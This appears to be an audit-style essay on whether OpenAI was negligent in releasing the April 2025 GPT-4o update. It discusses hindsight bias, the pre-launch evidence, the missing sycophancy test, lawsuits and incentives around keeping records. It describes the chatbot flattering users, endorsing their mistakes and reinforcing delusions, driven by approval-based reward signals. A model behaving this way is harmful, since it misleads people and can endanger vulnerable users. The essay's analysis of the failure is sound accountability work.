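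Professional experience may not protect an auditor from hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment in which judges considered a criminal case. Those who knew the outcome judged the harm significantly more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The researchers describe other evidence on judges as sparse and inconsistent.

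### How far a blind team helps

The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors would assess the defendant's care before learning what had happened. They doubt this is practical, partly because jurors could hardly fail to realize that there had been an accident. An audit team could likewise guess that something had gone wrong, since people seldom commission an audit of a release that went well.

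An auditor could make guessing harder by mixing cases. For example, a team might receive the design documents for five chatbot updates, only one of which had caused known trouble. Without knowing which one it was, the team would list what the release checks for each update should cover.

Even this would work badly for GPT-4o, because the case made sycophancy so well known that almost any AI specialist asked today would list it. It would be better to ask a language model whose training data ends before April 2025. The model may have learned about sycophancy from earlier research, but OpenAI's staff could have read that research too.

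If a blind team lists sycophancy, that shows a developer could have thought of it, but not that it deserved priority over hundreds of other behaviours. To help judge its priority, the auditor could give a second blind panel a description of the update, the evidence available before launch and the cost of a sycophancy test, then ask whether the panel would have required the test. A third panel would answer the same question after reading about the rollback. The difference between the second and third panels' answers would give a rough estimate of hindsight bias in this case.

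Nobody appears to have published such an exercise for the update, so the findings here rely on documents and events from before the launch. Their dates are unaffected by hindsight, but hindsight can influence which ones an auditor looks for.

### What people knew by 24 April

| Date | What people knew | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI staff debated emotional dependence on Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends that used OpenAI's technology | Shows early concern inside the company, though about a different product |
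| 2021 | A researcher described "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else | Names the hazard |
| 2022 | Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy | Shows that a competitor could build one |
| 2023 | An Anthropic study connected human preferences with sycophantic answers | Explains how training on approval could cause the problem |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI and MIT studied how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being | Shows that the company had begun to investigate the harm |
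| March 2025 | Users emailed OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT | A warning of new behaviour, but an ambiguous one |
| Before the launch | OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, told them not to be sycophantic | The strongest evidence, because it is the company's own rule |

The 2023 study is the most relevant to the cause of the flattery. According to Georgetown Law, the researchers used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanoes form mountains, to test preference models. Developers use these models in training to predict which answers people will like. The models sometimes rated a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake above a correct one. A developer who read the study would have had reason to expect more flattery from a new reward signal based on users' approval.

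The 2024 research is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users, followed 981 people for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the result surprised the researchers, who had expected the chatbot's new voice to matter. The study gave OpenAI a reason to worry about dependence, but it did not test flattery.

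Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. She told the newspaper in 2025 that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She may be right, but by then she knew about the deaths, so the memos and Slack messages from the debate over Replika would be better evidence.

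### A missing test and an overruled warning

OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a hazard, so it would be misleading to say only that the company "missed" it. OpenAI wrote that staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec already had a rule against it. But the release process had no way to measure sycophancy. In terms of the hazard model, OpenAI had recorded a cause of harm but had no adequate safeguard against it.

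Whether the missing test was an omission or an exclusion depends on records that OpenAI has not published. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also working on sycophancy tests. If someone had written before 24 April that the tests were too unreliable to use, the auditor would call their absence an exclusion and examine that reason. Without such a record, their absence counts as an omission.

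According to Georgetown Law, on 15 April OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks that its Preparedness Framework covers before release. That decision does not explain why nobody measured everyday flattery, because the framework deals with catastrophes and the decision concerned large-scale political persuasion.

The hazard model had partly worked by the time the testers voiced their unease, because OpenAI had asked people to look for odd behaviour and they had found some. Managers then had to choose between those impressions and good test results, and they chose the results. An auditor may criticize that decision but can't list it among the variables that nobody considered.

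How serious the decision was depends on what the testers said, and the two accounts differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. The dates and wording of its messages would settle the matter. If testers had named sycophancy and described how it could hurt someone, the launch would look more like recklessness than a failure of imagination.

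### What a test would have cost

OpenAI could have started from existing tests for sycophancy. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions, one of them from Anthropic. OpenAI would still have had to adapt them to long conversations and decide how much agreement was too much.

The other side of the Hand formula depends on the number of people exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. To illustrate with three invented figures, suppose 200 million of them used the update before the rollback, a test would have cost $500,000, and serious harm to one user counts as a loss of $50,000. The test would be worth its cost if it prevented ten such harms, or one for every 20 million users.

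A bad result might not have stopped the launch, though. OpenAI's tests for hallucination (making things up) and deception mostly tracked progress and did not directly block a release. If a bad sycophancy result had only a 50 per cent chance of changing the decision, the test would have to reveal 20 avoidable harms to be worth running, which is still a low threshold of one for every 10 million users.

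OpenAI could fairly object that the same arithmetic would justify testing hundreds of other behaviours. At $500,000 each, 300 tests would cost $150 million, so a careful developer has to choose which behaviours to test. Sycophancy was a stronger candidate than most because the Model Spec prohibited it and the engineers had just added a reward signal that could be expected to increase it.

An auditor should not use the known injuries to estimate the expected harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But these cases involve ChatGPT generally, and HH was available for only a few days, so including them would count harm from other versions. It would also introduce hindsight.

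### OpenAI's best defence

OpenAI has two good arguments, and both appear in its account of 2 May.

First, the changes looked beneficial when engineers tested them one at a time, and may have caused the problem only in combination. The company initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory may have worsened the sycophancy in some conversations. Interactions like this are hard to predict, so an auditor should be slow to blame a developer for missing one.

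But OpenAI could have measured the sycophancy without predicting how the separate changes would interact. Under its own process, engineers combine the changes into one model and evaluate that model before launch, and they could have included a sycophancy test at that stage. The difficulty of predicting the interaction therefore excuses the engineers who missed it, but not the lack of a sycophancy test on the finished model.

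The cause may also have been simpler than an interaction. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams who examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, instead mentioned a system message with unintended effects. An auditor would need the training records to decide between these explanations, but testing the finished model could have helped in either case.

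OpenAI's other argument is that people had only recently begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company wrote that it had seen less of this a year earlier and that this use had not been a primary focus. If that is right, a reasonable developer in April 2025 would have expected less harm from flattery than one would today.

OpenAI's staff had learned from Replika years earlier that vulnerable people could become attached to a chatbot, which weakens this argument. Still, Replika sold companionship, while many people used ChatGPT as a search engine or for schoolwork. Knowing that some users of a companion app become dependent does not establish how many users of a general assistant will. OpenAI could support its case with figures on how personal use grew between 2024 and April 2025.

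Even strong figures would not justify leaving out the sycophancy test, because a chatbot that approves a hopeless business plan or a mistaken tax calculation can hurt someone who never discusses their feelings with it. The novelty of personal advice affects how severe the likely harm seemed, but there were already reasons to measure sycophancy.

### The findings

| Gap | Finding | Confidence | What could change it |
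|---|---|---|---|
| No release check measured sycophancy | Unreasonable | High | A record from before the launch that gives a sound reason for waiting |
| The checks paid little attention to vulnerable users who seek personal advice | Probably unreasonable | Moderate | Figures showing that such use was rare until shortly before the launch |
| Nobody predicted how the training changes would combine | Reasonable | Moderate | Earlier tests in which similar changes had combined badly |
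| Managers launched despite the testers' unease | A poor decision, not an omission | High that it was not an omission; low on how serious it was | The testers' messages |

The first finding warrants high confidence because several kinds of evidence support it. OpenAI knew about the hazard, had a rule against it, could have adapted existing tests to detect it, and admits that its release process included no such tests. The finding does not establish legal liability, because a plaintiff would also have to prove that an injury occurred and that a test would have prevented it.

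When OpenAI withdrew HH, the April 2025 update, it restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A test that only compared the two versions might have shown that HH was worse without revealing that GG was also too sycophantic. OpenAI needed to set a limit on acceptable sycophancy as well as measure it.

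### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let some users try certain updates early. Finally, it promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

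These promises sensibly address the missing test and the overruled warning separately, because a new test would not help if managers could ignore it, and more respect for testers would not guarantee that anyone measured the next problem. But in July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still unable to recognize harmful patterns over a long conversation. Commercial pressure continued. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily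 users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

An auditor can use these changes to see which precautions were feasible for OpenAI. The changes are weak evidence that OpenAI should have taken those precautions sooner, because companies often learn from mistakes that a careful competitor could also have made.

### The lawsuits

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI was negligent in releasing the update. The pending cases mostly concern GPT-4o or ChatGPT as a whole, so a verdict might do little to settle that question.

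In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says one complaint alleges that a user's death was a foreseeable consequence of releasing inadequately tested products. By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

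*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further suits, filed separately in October by the attorneys general of eight states, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. This is more serious than an accusation that OpenAI left out a test, because it suggests that OpenAI wanted the behaviour. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy and its quick rollback of the update are evidence against that, though its interest in how often users return is some evidence for it.

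*New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) summarizes three private suits filed the same week. One concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, and the other two allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT caused psychosis. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

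OpenAI may argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, as it did when a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument defines the harm narrowly, as one man's plan, and would be harder to make about sycophancy, which OpenAI had already identified as a general fault in its model.

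### Getting the records

Most of what the public knows about the update comes from the company's own account and from employees who spoke to reporters, some anonymously. An auditor would need much more. Georgetown Law published a list of open questions, which points to the records worth requesting:

- internal research and messages about sycophancy from before the launch
- the approval process, and the name of whoever authorized the release
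- the results of each evaluation, the results for earlier versions, and the threshold for release
- reports of sycophantic behaviour from testers and users, and what the company did about them
- tests of whether the later fixes worked

A voluntary auditor can only ask a company for relevant documents. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can usually force the company to hand them over, but only after someone claims an injury, and the documents may stay confidential. Neither California's SB 53 nor Anthropic's policy requires an independent audit of every release.

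If a developer refuses access, the auditor should report which findings depend on the missing records. Treating every refusal as an admission would be unfair, because companies have legitimate reasons to protect users' conversations and training methods. But if a company says it had a good reason for leaving out a test and won't show any record of that reason, the auditor should not count that reason in the company's favor.

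### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whom the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, while one who works for plaintiffs has a reason to be harsh. A contract signed before the work begins can reduce the pressure to be lenient by fixing the fee, the list of records and the right to publish. It is also safer if someone other than the developer selects the blind teams, since the developer could fill them with people who share its assumptions.

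Independence matters for evidence as well as for auditors. OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy test is believable because it damages the company. Its statement that personal advice was a recent use helps the company, so an auditor should check it against usage data. Former employees may have seen events first-hand but may also have quarrelled with their employer. Lawyers' summaries of their own complaints present one side.

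### The incentive not to write hazards down

The records that make an audit possible can also help someone sue. If OpenAI had never written a rule against sycophancy or discussed the risk, the finding against it would be weaker. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general have already cited OpenAI's own admissions in complaints about another matter, an incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

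A cautious lawyer might therefore advise engineers to discuss hazards only by telephone. That would harm safety, because colleagues can't check or act on a list that nobody wrote down. It might not protect the company either, since courts and auditors also ask what the company should have known.

US evidence law offers partial protection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, and many states have similar rules. A company can therefore add a sycophancy test after an injury without the test being used to prove it was careless before. The rule generally doesn't protect a memo written before the injury, so a worried engineer might still hesitate to write one.

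Auditors can encourage honest records through how they grade findings. A developer that named a hazard and gave a sensible reason for postponing a test should get a better finding than one that never considered the hazard, even if both released the same product. A missing record should not earn a better finding than an honest but mistaken one. The auditor must also check that the reason influenced what the developer did, or companies will learn to attach a standard excuse to every hazard they can think of.

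Some conflict will remain, because a developer that records a serious hazard and then ignores it deserves more blame than one that overlooked it. OpenAI's safest response to its testers' unease would have been to delay the update and find out what was bothering them. A note explaining the delay would then have been evidence of care.
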